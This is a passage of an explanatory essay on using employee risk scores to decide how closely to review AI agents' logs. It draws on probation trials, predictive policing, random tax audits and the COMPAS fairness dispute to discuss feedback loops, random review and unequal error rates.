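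Low scorers' agents should always have some chance of review, even when reviewers have so little time that, under the one-chance calculation, they would spend all of it on high scorers' agents. In this example, low scorers cause a fifth of the harm, and they might cause more if they learned that nobody would read their agents' logs.

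## What happened when people were supervised according to a risk score?

Some probation departments use a computer's forecast of how likely people are to reoffend to decide how often those people must see an officer. This is the closest tested parallel to score-based monitoring. In Philadelphia, low scorers who saw an officer half as often as usual faced new charges at about the same rate. High scorers also faced new charges at about the same rate under intensive supervision as under ordinary supervision, but more of them went to jail. An employer therefore has some reason to think it can safely review low scorers' agents less. It has less reason to expect that reviewing high scorers' agents more will make the high scorers behave better, although monitoring software, unlike a probation officer, can stop an action before it takes effect.

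### Matching supervision to risk

People on probation serve their sentence in the community, and people on parole have left prison before the end of theirs. Both groups must follow rules such as reporting to an officer, taking drug tests and paying fines. Breaking one of these rules is called a technical violation, and it can lead to jail even if the person has committed no new crime.

Officers often have more than a hundred cases each, so it makes sense to spend the most time on the people most likely to commit a serious crime. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2020), a US policy organisation, warned that intensive supervision leaves low-risk people worse off than no intervention. The demands of reporting to an officer may be part of the reason. Philadelphia had over 40,000 people reporting to a single downtown office, where they might wait for hours among other offenders for a meeting of about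 15 minutes. Someone with a steady job could lose it by missing that much work.

The evidence that intensive supervision makes low-risk people more likely to be rearrested was thin. *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders* (Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues, 2010) reviews the earlier studies. In one from Georgia, police rearrested 42% of low-risk people under intensive supervision and 27% of those under ordinary supervision, but the intensive group had only 12 people. Another study, which reanalysed data from several states, found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. That study also found that high-risk people who had more contact with officers had lower rearrest rates. But it compared people by how much contact they actually received, so those who received more may have differed in other ways. Doleac and LaForest (2022), who reviewed studies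 that compare similar groups of people, still described the evidence on the effects of probation and parole as "extremely limited".

Barnes and colleagues also point out that an accurate risk score doesn't show that any particular kind of supervision works, just as an accurate diagnosis doesn't show that any particular treatment works. A score can correctly identify who will probably offend even if frequent meetings with an officer do nothing to stop them. A department therefore has to test each level of supervision on the people whose scores would assign them to it. The same reasoning applies to using risk scores to decide how closely to monitor AI agents.

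### Fewer visits for low scorers

Philadelphia's probation department ran such a test in 2007 and 2008. It used a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees, each of which uses people's criminal records and other facts to predict what they will do. The researchers classed people as low-risk if more than half of the trees predicted that they would not be charged with a serious crime, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, within two years. Most of these people still had long records. They had faced about 21 charges on average before the test, and 29% had at some point been charged with a serious crime.

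The researchers randomly assigned 800 of 1,559 low-risk people to light supervision and left the other 759 under ordinary supervision. They planned for people under light supervision to visit the office once every six months and the others once a month. People under light supervision actually came about 2.4 times a year and the others about 4.5 times, so the trial tested a much smaller cut than planned. Light supervision still saved a lot of work, since its officers averaged 323 active cases each, compared with 135 under ordinary supervision.

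After a year, 16.0% of the people assigned to light supervision had a new charge, compared with 15.0% of the others. The figures were 1.6% and 3.0% for serious crimes, and 15.0% and 16.5% for time in the local jail. None of these differences was statistically significant. *The effects of low-intensity supervision for lower-risk probationers* (Barnes, Hyatt and colleagues, 2012) extended the follow-up to 18 months and again found no increase in how many people reoffended or how often. It also checked drug tests, missed contacts and absconding, and found no sign of added danger to the public. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to which programmes work, rates light supervision for low-risk people as "Promising".

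The trial could have missed a modest increase in crime. With groups of this size, the result for new charges is compatible with anything from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about five. About 18% of the people assigned to light supervision were found ineligible and had ordinary supervision instead, which would have made any difference between the groups look smaller.

Everyone received some supervision. If officers had no contact with someone for six months, they issued a warrant, and people arrested for a new crime went back to ordinary supervision. An employer that followed this example would keep a minimum of review for low scorers' agents and return people to ordinary review after a serious incident.

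### Closer supervision for high scorers

Cutting visits for low-risk people frees officers' time, but this improves public safety only if officers can use that time to prevent crime. *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (Hyatt and Barnes, 2015) describes a second Philadelphia trial, which tested whether supervising high-risk people more closely would prevent crime. The trial covered 832 men whom the department's model had newly classed as likely to commit a serious crime within two years. The researchers randomly assigned 447 to intensive supervision and 385 to ordinary supervision.

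Men under intensive supervision had to see an officer every week and take a drug test every month. Officers were meant to have no more than 50 cases each, so that they had time for monthly home visits. They were also meant to apply a "zero-tolerance" policy to broken rules. According to CrimeSolutions, neither the officers nor the men knew they were in a trial.

| Within one year | Intensive supervision | Ordinary supervision |
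|---|---|---|
| New criminal charge | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Absconded at least once | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| Hearing for a technical violation | 29% | 12.4% |
| Time in the local jail | 67.6% | 55.3% |

The difference in new charges could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no significant difference for any type of crime. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, since its result is compatible with a fall of up to about eight percentage points. But more of the men under intensive supervision spent time in jail, where they couldn't commit crimes on the street, and this alone should have lowered their rate of new charges a little.

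The other three differences were statistically significant, but they partly reflect the supervision itself. The department counted a man as a possible absconder after he missed two appointments in a row without an excuse. A man who disappeared for three weeks would miss three weekly appointments but at most one monthly one. Drug tests and home visits also gave officers more chances to find a violation, and zero tolerance gave them less freedom to overlook it. The extra jail stays presumably came mostly from these violations, since the men did not face more new charges.

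A defender of intensive supervision could reply that it deterred some crimes and exposed a larger share of the rest. If it prevented a fifth of crimes and raised the chance of a charge for each remaining crime by a quarter, the number of charges would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Hyatt and Barnes expected closer surveillance to uncover crimes sooner, but the time to a first arrest was almost identical in the two groups. This is only weak evidence against the reply, because fewer crimes would lengthen the time to a first arrest and quicker detection would shorten it, so the two effects could cancel out.

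CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective". Hyatt and Barnes suggest that departments put the effort into treatment instead, such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

### The RAND trials

An older set of trials had similar results. Between 1986 and 1991, the research organisation RAND evaluated 14 intensive supervision programmes in nine US states, with about 2,000 participants. Each site chose participants by its own criteria rather than by a common risk score, so these trials mainly test the effect of closer supervision. *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) reports the averages for the first year. Police arrested 37% of the people in the intensive programmes and 33% of those in the comparison groups. In the intensive programmes, 65% had technical violations and 24% returned to prison, compared with 38% and 15% in the comparison groups.

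The averages for arrests and technical violations aren't directly comparable, because those for intensive supervision cover all 14 sites, while those for the comparison groups cover only the eight sites where the alternative was routine supervision. At the three Georgia sites, both groups saw their officers about equally often. In Milwaukee, judges and officers overrode the random assignment.

Averaged across the eight sites that compared intensive with routine supervision, arrest rates were 36% under intensive supervision and 29% under routine supervision. Technical violation rates were 61% and 43%, a smaller gap than the published averages suggest. Violations were more common under intensive supervision at all eight sites. Arrests were more common at seven, but none of those differences was statistically significant on its own.

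In Houston, 81% of people under intensive supervision had a technical violation, compared with 33% under routine parole. The two groups' arrest rates were much closer, at 44% and 40%. But 21% of the intensive group went back to prison for technical violations, compared with 4% of the routine parole group.

Petersilia and Turner found that people with technical violations at the California and Texas sites were no more likely than others to be arrested for new crimes. This gives little support to sending people to prison for technical violations on the grounds that they are an early sign of crime. The test isn't perfect, because someone in jail for a violation has less opportunity to commit a new crime.

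The main exception is Ventura County in California, where police arrested 32% of the intensive group and 53% of the comparison group. Closer supervision may explain this result, but the evidence is mixed. The intensive group there saw officers 7.4 times a month, more than at the other California sites. However, people in the programme in Macon, Georgia, saw officers about 16 times a month and had an arrest rate of 42%, while those in Seattle saw them 3.4 times and had a rate of 46%. With 14 sites, one good result could also be luck.

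Help may matter more than surveillance. At the California and Texas sites, people who took part in more activities such as counselling, paid work and community service had recidivism rates 10 to 20% lower, though they might have done better anyway. *An Intensive Supervision Program That Worked* (Paparozzi and Gendreau, 2005) compares 240 high-risk parolees under intensive supervision with 240 under traditional parole, and emphasises treatment services, the officers' approach and support from the organisation. That comparison wasn't randomised either. An employer could offer comparable help by training a careless employee or setting up her agent with safer permissions.

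### Policing from a list

Police have also used risk scores to choose whom to watch. The people they scored weren't necessarily serving a sentence, which makes them more like employees. In 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people whom a model had rated at high risk of being killed. The model counted how many of the people arrested alongside someone had later become homicide victims. It also counted victims one step further away, among people arrested alongside those people. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who weren't on it.

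Commanders received almost no guidance on how to use the list, and most simply told their officers to contact the people on it. People on the list were 39% more likely than similar people to interact with the police over the next year, but they were no less likely to be shot or killed. Homicides in the city were already falling before the list came out, and they continued to fall afterward.

Police were also 2.9 times as likely to arrest someone on the list for a shooting, although this comes from only nine people on the list and five in the matched group. The department told the researchers that officers had looked at the list for suspects after shootings, so a man could become a suspect because he was forecast as a possible victim. An employee could likewise become a suspect if her risk score rose because a thief had stolen her password. Saunders and colleagues think the list may have helped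 to solve shootings, but they found no sign that it prevented them.

Only three of the 405 people killed in the following year were on the list. People on the list were over 200 times as likely to be killed as residents without a criminal record, but more than 99% of those on the list survived the year.

Later versions of the model scored far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that almost 400,000 people had a score in 2018. Anyone arrested in the four years before the calculation was scored, even if they had no history of violence and no conviction. The department then left the scores unchanged for nearly two and a half years.

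Officers also misunderstood the scores. One commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department had identified only 16% as gang members in its data. Every officer could look up the scores, and the department shared them with the county sheriff and sometimes with prosecutors. The model's developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which would be a large improvement. But neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

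The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used its list more aggressively. According to Southern Legal Counsel, a legal organisation that sued for the office's records, the programme began in 2011. An algorithm picked out "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, and deputies visited their homes. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that deputies looked for reasons to issue citations, such as long grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets. It quotes a deputy's email saying that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". Wilson writes for the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented four residents who sued the sheriff.

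One of the four, Robert Jones, had a son on the list. He told FOX 13 that deputies had come to his home hundreds of times in a year and arrested him six times, once because of overgrown grass (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). The grass may have been too long, but neighbours with equally long grass and no son on the list would probably not have been arrested for it.

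In December 2024 the sheriff's office settled the lawsuit for $105,000. Wilson reports that the office agreed the visits had violated the residents' constitutional rights and promised never to revive the programme. The office told FOX 13 that settling was "strictly a financial decision" and concerned only those four people. In 2022 it said that its approach reduced crime, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). Even if crime did fall, the visits may not have caused the drop, as Chicago's homicide figures illustrate.

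### What carries over to AI agents

An employer that monitors high scorers' agents more closely should expect something like technical violations. Suppose a company requires only high scorers to get approval before their agents send files outside the company. A high scorer who forgets violates the policy, but a colleague who sends the same files without approval does not. High scorers will then have more violations on record even if their agents do no more harm, and those violations could raise their scores further. The company should therefore count harm, such as lost data, separately from breaches of its monitoring rules.

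The disappointing results for high scorers mainly concern deterrence, and a company can monitor agents without relying on deterrence. A probation officer who sees a man on Monday can't stop him from robbing a shop on Thursday, but monitoring software can hold an agent's export of a customer database until someone has checked it, whether or not the employee who deployed the agent changes her behaviour.

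Intensive supervision also left most of a person's life unobserved. Petersilia and Turner estimate that contact averaged less than two hours a month per person, whereas an agent's log can cover everything the agent does. Closer monitoring of agents could therefore prevent harm where closer probation did not, if reviewers recognise harmful actions. Agent monitoring is more like intensive supervision when reviewers read the logs only after an action has taken effect.

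Pew's warning about harm to low-risk people probably matters little for unobtrusive log review, which, unlike an office visit, doesn't make an employee travel or miss work. The warning is more relevant to holds and approvals.

Another difference is that the people in the probation trials had been convicted of crimes, which gave the state a reason to restrict them that an employer doesn't have. Reoffending is also far more common than deliberate harm by employees. About four in ten of Philadelphia's high-risk men faced a new charge of some kind within a year, while a good risk score for employees might be right about fewer than two in 100 of the people it flagged. If an employer copied Philadelphia's intensive supervision for the employees it flagged, nearly all of them would have no harmful plans to deter.

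An employer could test closer monitoring with less bias than a probation department can. It could randomly assign half of its high scorers to closer review. Auditors who don't know who was in which group could later check both groups' logs equally thoroughly, so that closer review wouldn't inflate one group's incident count. Suppose a company has 800 high scorers, 10% of whom would normally cause a careless incident in a year, and the auditors find every incident. If closer review cut the rate to 5%, the trial would have about a three in four chance of showing a statistically significant difference. If it cut the rate only to 8%, the chance would be about one in six.

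## Does closer monitoring make a high score confirm itself?

Closer monitoring can make a high score confirm itself if reviewers' findings raise the score and the company doesn't account for how closely they looked. Reviewers check an employee's agents because the employee's score is high, and the violations they find raise it further. The same violations by other people's agents go unrecorded, so a useless score can look accurate. The company can weaken this feedback loop by reviewing some sessions at random, but random review reveals little about rare, serious harm.

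### Violations that nobody records

The firm in the earlier example reads every agent session of the 8% of staff with high scores and 13% of everyone else's. If a fault in the model makes agents break a company rule in one session out of 100, whoever deployed them, then in 10,000 sessions high scorers' agents would break the rule 8 times and other people's agents 92 times. Reviewers would find all 8 violations in the first group and 12 in the second. In the firm's records, 40% of violations would come from the agents of 8% of the staff, although those agents broke the rule at the same rate as everyone else's.

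If reviewers read only about 2% of the other sessions, 80% of recorded violations would come from the same 8% of staff, which is the pattern Mimecast advertises. Mimecast's figure may have a different origin, but a customer that found this pattern in its own records couldn't treat it as proof that the score worked.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Medical researchers call it verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already seem ill, they can't tell how many of the others had the disease. A company makes the problem worse if it records unread logs as clean, because a model trained on those records will learn that low scorers' agents never do anything wrong.

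Some products do use findings to update the score. Microsoft recalculates an employee's risk level every 24 hours from all their active alerts. Skyhigh Security's *User Risk Attributes* lists inputs that include a rise in a person's data loss incidents over the last 100 days, compared with their own history and with other users. This creates a loop only if people with high scores also face tighter rules or closer review.

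Microsoft's products allow that combination. Administrators can use high-severity alerts from data loss rules as an input to the risk score, and a company can make the same rules stricter for people with high scores. Breaches of the stricter rules could then keep a score high, like technical violations in the probation trials.

### An urn with two employees

Suppose Nora's and Sam's agents break rules equally often, but Nora has two violations on record and Sam has one. Each week the company picks one of the two employees at random, with probability proportional to their recorded violations, and reviews that person's agent. For simplicity, assume every review finds one violation, which the company adds to that person's record.

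In the first week, the company picks Nora with probability 2/3, which brings the records to 3 and 1 and her share to 3/4. Otherwise it picks Sam, the records become 2 and 2, and her share falls to 1/2. Her expected share is

(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

The same thing happens every week. If Nora has *n* violations on record and Sam has *s*, her expected share after the next review is

[*n*/(*n* + *s*)] × [(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *s* + 1)] + [*s*/(*n* + *s*)] × [*n*/(*n* + *s* + 1)] = *n*/(*n* + *s*).

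So her expected share stays at two thirds however long the reviews go on, even though the true share is half. If only some reviews find a violation, the records just grow more slowly. A company that always reviewed the employee with the longer record would do even worse, because it would never review Sam's agents again.

This is a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses such urns to model police patrols. When the true rates are equal, each colour's share of the urn settles at a level that depends only on the starting counts and luck. If Nora starts with a record of 2 and Sam with a record of 1, Nora has a 75% chance of ending up with more than half of the reviews and a 19% chance of more than 90%. Sam's chance of more than 90% is 1%. After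 several hundred reviews, the difference between their records could look like overwhelming evidence that their true rates differ.

If the true rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues prove this for rates of 10% and 11%. But this concentration can take a very long time. At those rates, the ratio between the two records grows roughly as the eleventh root of the longer record, so for the ratio to increase ninefold, the longer record must grow about 31 billion times. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would have to grow 81 times, which would still take years at one review a week. For employees with similar habits, early luck therefore matters much more than this long-run effect.

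Ensign and colleagues' correction discards each finding with a probability equal to the chance of having looked. If the police go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, they discard 90% of what they find in the first and 10% of what they find in the second. In the first week of the employee example, the company reviews Nora with probability 2/3 and keeps a third of the violations it finds, so it adds one to her record with probability 2/9. It reviews Sam with probability 1/3 and keeps two thirds, which also gives 2/9. New entries are equally likely for both, so Nora's share moves toward a half.

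A company could keep all its data by dividing the number of violations by the number of reviews. If it found 200 violations in 400 reviews of Nora's agents and 100 in 200 reviews of Sam's, the rate would be 50% for both. The company would also have to record the reviews that found no violations.

### What happened in the policing simulations

The best-known demonstration uses drug crime in Oakland, California. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, but estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice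 the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

So far the algorithm had only reproduced a bias in the records. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would discover 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed these extra crimes back into it. Its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already targeted. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows how a loop would work if extra patrols found extra crime, but not how strong it would be in a real city.

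Critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and used crime reports rather than arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study's data also included reports without an arrest, and that reports can be biased too, because some communities call the police more readily than others.

In their Oakland simulation, Ensign and colleagues found that an urn model updated only with crimes that patrols discovered sent all the police to one of two areas, when the correct share was 57%. Giving half the weight to crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

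*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a field experiment in Los Angeles with an algorithm that used crimes reported mostly by the public. Each day, officers got a patrol map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but so did crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. The experiment also lasted less than eight months in each police division and compared the algorithm with analysts who may have been biased themselves, so it is weak evidence about a feedback loop that builds up over years.

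In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) ran 300-day simulations with real crime records from Baltimore. They found feedback loops both in PredPol's method and in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest. PredPol's method was usually fairer and more accurate on average, but police became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight of its scenarios. The bias rose and fell as reported crime shifted, and when the simulation used all types of crime, patrols mostly drifted toward white neighbourhoods. A feedback loop can therefore magnify whatever imbalance the data contain, so a company can't assume it knows in advance which employees the loop will harm.

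Reviewing agents' logs is more like policing drugs than policing burglary. Burglary victims call the police, but nobody outside the company complains when an agent copies a file into an unapproved tool, so most violations of this kind are found only if someone looks. Dropping the score wouldn't necessarily help, because analysts who follow their own hunches can also keep checking the same people.

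### What random tax audits revealed

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces a similar problem, because it learns how much tax someone underreported only if it audits them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

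Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what audits of other claimants would have found. They used nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers whom the IRS had selected at random within broad groups, and simulated different ways to choose the same number of claimants for audit.

| How the claimants are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
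|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of tax from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The racial gap reversed when the model predicted total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, and these mistakes led to large overclaims of credits. But the claimants who underreported the most tax usually hid business income and were disproportionately not Black. Targeting total underreporting would also have found more unpaid tax, about $10,200 per audit instead of $6,000. The IRS would have needed more skilled staff, since auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants.

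The choice of target was only one cause of the racial gap. A model that predicted overclaimed credits produced a larger gap than actual overclaims would have justified, so its prediction errors also differed by race.

Elzayn and colleagues did not find that a feedback loop caused the disparity. Their study is relevant here because targeted audits alone could not have revealed the disparity. Those audits provide no data on returns the IRS did not select, and many check only a few items, while the random audits cover almost the whole return. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used random audits in the same way and found that misreporting becomes more common as income rises, even though the IRS had recently audited the lowest earners as often as the highest.

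An employer could make the same mistake when it chooses what its score predicts. Pasting text into an unapproved chatbot is easy to detect, so a score trained on violations might mostly identify people who do that. The employees whose agents could lose the most data might be database engineers who never do. Random reviews would help the employer notice this, but only if reviewers looked for every kind of harm and recorded how serious it was.

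### Random reviews and weighted findings

The simplest remedy is to set aside a fixed share of reviews for sessions chosen at random. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), a team that included IRS staff, tested this approach for tax audits in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulating 600 audits a year on returns from 2006 to 2014. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underreporting brought in $43.6 million, but the model's estimate of average underreporting among all taxpayers was off by 16.4%. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the error to 6.1% and brought in $41.3 million, a drop within the margin of error. Choosing all of them at random brought in only $12.7 million.

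A company could train its score only on the random reviews. The IRS trains one of its main risk models this way, using about 15,000 random audits a year. This stops a high score from confirming itself, because the score no longer produces extra training data about the same person. But it leaves most of what reviewers find unused, and Henderson and colleagues got better predictions when they also included audits that weren't random.

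The alternative is to use every review and weight each finding by the inverse of its chance of review. In the firm at the start of this section, the 8 violations by high scorers' agents count once each, because reviewers were certain to read those sessions. The 12 violations by other people's agents count about 7.7 times each (1 / 0.13), for a total of about 92. After weighting, the high scorers, who are 8% of the staff, correctly account for 8% of violations.

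Weighting fails if some people have no chance of review, because there are no findings about them to weight. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the usual corrections assume that everyone has some chance of being observed, which is rarely true when people decide whom to check. An employer can make it true by setting a minimum chance of review for everyone.

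Very small chances of review also make the estimates erratic. Henderson and colleagues' weighted method was off by only 0.4% on average, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 31%, compared with 9% for always auditing the highest predictions. If a company used this method, a violation found at a 1% chance of review would count as 100. That weight makes sense for estimating how common violations are, but the company shouldn't put 100 violations on one employee's record.

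Reviewers also shouldn't know which sessions came from people with high scores. Semsar and colleagues note that officers tend to be more vigilant in places where a model has predicted crime. An analyst who sees a high score may likewise record an ambiguous action as a violation, and weighting by the chance of review wouldn't correct for that.

### When expiry dates help

An expiry date limits how long one finding can keep leading to others. Suppose an employee's agent makes a recordable mistake in 30% of weeks. Ordinary review catches a fifth of these mistakes, and the close review that comes with a high score catches them all. One finding gives her a high score, which lasts until she has gone a set number of weeks without another.

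| Weeks without a finding before the score resets | Time with a high score if review stays ordinary | Time with a high score if it brings close review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% |
| 4 | 22% | 39% |
| 13 | 55% | 95% |

With a one-week limit, like Purview's default, the loop hardly matters. With a 13-week limit, she almost never escapes it, although her agent makes no more mistakes than before. But the shorter limit also makes the company forget real warning signs sooner.

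Expiry works in this example because everybody still gets ordinary review. Without that minimum, expiry can backfire. If the company in the urn example counted only the last ten violations, all ten would eventually belong to just one person, Nora or Sam, by chance, and the company would never review the other again. Ensign and colleagues also found that the runaway persisted when old records gradually disappeared. In Baltimore, hot-spot policing spread police less and less evenly in six of eight scenarios when it used one month of records, and in three of eight when it used a longer history.

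### The cost of seeing rare incidents

Suppose a serious incident occurs in one agent session out of 10,000. Reviewers who recognised every incident would need to read 10,000 random sessions on average to see one. Even then they would have a 37% chance of seeing none (0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to read about 30,000:

ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

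At five minutes a session, 10,000 reviews take about 830 hours and 30,000 take 2,500 hours. A team that spent four hours a week on random reviews would need about four years to read 10,000 sessions. To train a score on even 100 serious incidents, a company would need about a million random reviews, which would take one analyst more than 40 years of full-time work.

Common violations are much easier to study. If agents break some rule in one session out of 100, the same 10,000 reviews would turn up about 100 violations, enough for a rough check of whether high scorers' agents break rules more often. For serious harm, the company would do better to rely on incidents that come to light regardless of monitoring, such as a customer finding her data for sale, much as police rely on crimes reported by the public. A deployer's high score doesn't make a customer more likely to complain, though such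 incidents will be few and some thefts will never surface.

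## Can one score be fair to every group of employees?

When groups break rules at different recorded rates, no score can pass every common test of fairness unless it predicts perfectly. For example, contractors may have a higher recorded rate than permanent staff. If a flag is right equally often in both groups and catches the same share of rule-breakers in each, it will flag a larger share of harmless contractors than of harmless permanent staff. This matters little if a flag only leads someone to read a log, but much more if it blocks an agent. The gap between the groups can also be a sign that the company records violations unevenly, or that the score relies on proxies for traits such as national origin or disability.

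### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about this concerns COMPAS, software that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Some US judges consult the rating when deciding whether to release someone before trial. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests, and counted a score of 5 or more as higher-risk. The table uses error rates from Long's *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) and arrest rates from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). The last row follows from the others.

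| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share rated higher-risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated lower-risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those rated higher-risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because it had rated Black defendants higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants among people with no new arrest. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, answered that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp accused ProPublica of faulty statistics and found that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

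Both sides had their main facts right, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the data that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The arrest rates in the table are therefore too high, though the mistake hardly changed the false positive rates.

### Why the two tests conflict

Northpointe and ProPublica counted the same false alarms, but Northpointe divided them by the number of people the score flagged, while ProPublica divided them by the number of people who were harmless. When a group has few harmless people, the same number of false alarms produces a higher rate by ProPublica's measure.

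Suppose a share *p* of a group breaks a rule, and a score flags a share *t* of the rule-breakers and a share *f* of everyone else. The flagged people then include *tp* rule-breakers and *f*(1 − *p*) harmless people. Since the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who break the rule, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless people for each rule-breaker among them:

*f*(1 − *p*) / *tp* = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

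Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × *t*.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the score produces no false positives.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. The three conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that harmless people have the same average score in both groups, and that harmful people do too. A score can meet all three only if both groups have the same proportion of harmful people or the score predicts perfectly.

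A short calculation shows why. A calibrated score's average in a group equals the group's base rate. If harmless people score *x* on average and harmful people score *y*, then

*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, and so *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the fraction on the right is undefined. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so an employer that replaced its software with the judgement of experienced analysts would face the same conflict.

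### What a flag costs a contractor

Suppose a company has 5,000 permanent employees and 2,500 contractors. Each year it records violations by the agents of 2% of the permanent employees and 4% of the contractors. Its risk score has a PPV of 20% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups.

| | Permanent staff | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded violation | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 60 |
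| People without one | 4,900 | 2,400 |
| Of these, flagged | 240 | 240 |
| Share of flagged people with a violation | 20% | 20% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 4.9% | 10% |

A flag is right one time in five for both contractors and permanent employees, so an analyst who sees one has no reason to treat contractors differently. But a harmless contractor is twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless permanent employee.

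Chouldechova shows that the average burden on harmless members of two groups differs by the burden of a flag multiplied by the gap between the groups' false positive rates. If a flag means only that an analyst reads a log, the burden on a contractor is close to zero, and so is the difference. The main danger is that the analyst finds a trivial violation that nobody would have found in a colleague's log, which raises the contractors' recorded violation rate.

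If a flag blocks a person's agent for seven days, a harmless contractor loses an average of 0.7 days a year and a harmless permanent employee loses 0.34. Most people lose nothing, but one harmless contractor in ten loses a whole week. A permanent employee still draws a salary during that week, but a contractor who is paid by the job may lose a week's income, and her client may not renew the contract.

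The company could raise the threshold for contractors until it flagged only 4.9% of the harmless ones. If scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, it would flag about 118 harmless contractors instead of 240, but catch only 45 of the 100 violators instead of 60. A flagged contractor would have a 28% chance of being a violator, compared with 20% for a flagged permanent employee. Permanent staff could object that the company was flagging them on weaker evidence. Chouldechova still thinks it may sometimes be best to accept unequal predictive values in return for equal error rates.

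The company could also equalise the rates by treating permanent staff worse. Flagging 10% of harmless permanent employees would add 250 false alarms without helping any contractor. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows a similar problem when a designer insists on both calibration and one equal error rate, because the result is no better than making some of an existing model's predictions at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates complaints that compare one person's treatment with another's from complaints that don't. Flagging more permanent staff would address a contractor's complaint that her colleagues were flagged less often, but not her complaint that she lost a week's work to a false alarm.

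### Are unequal error rates unfair?

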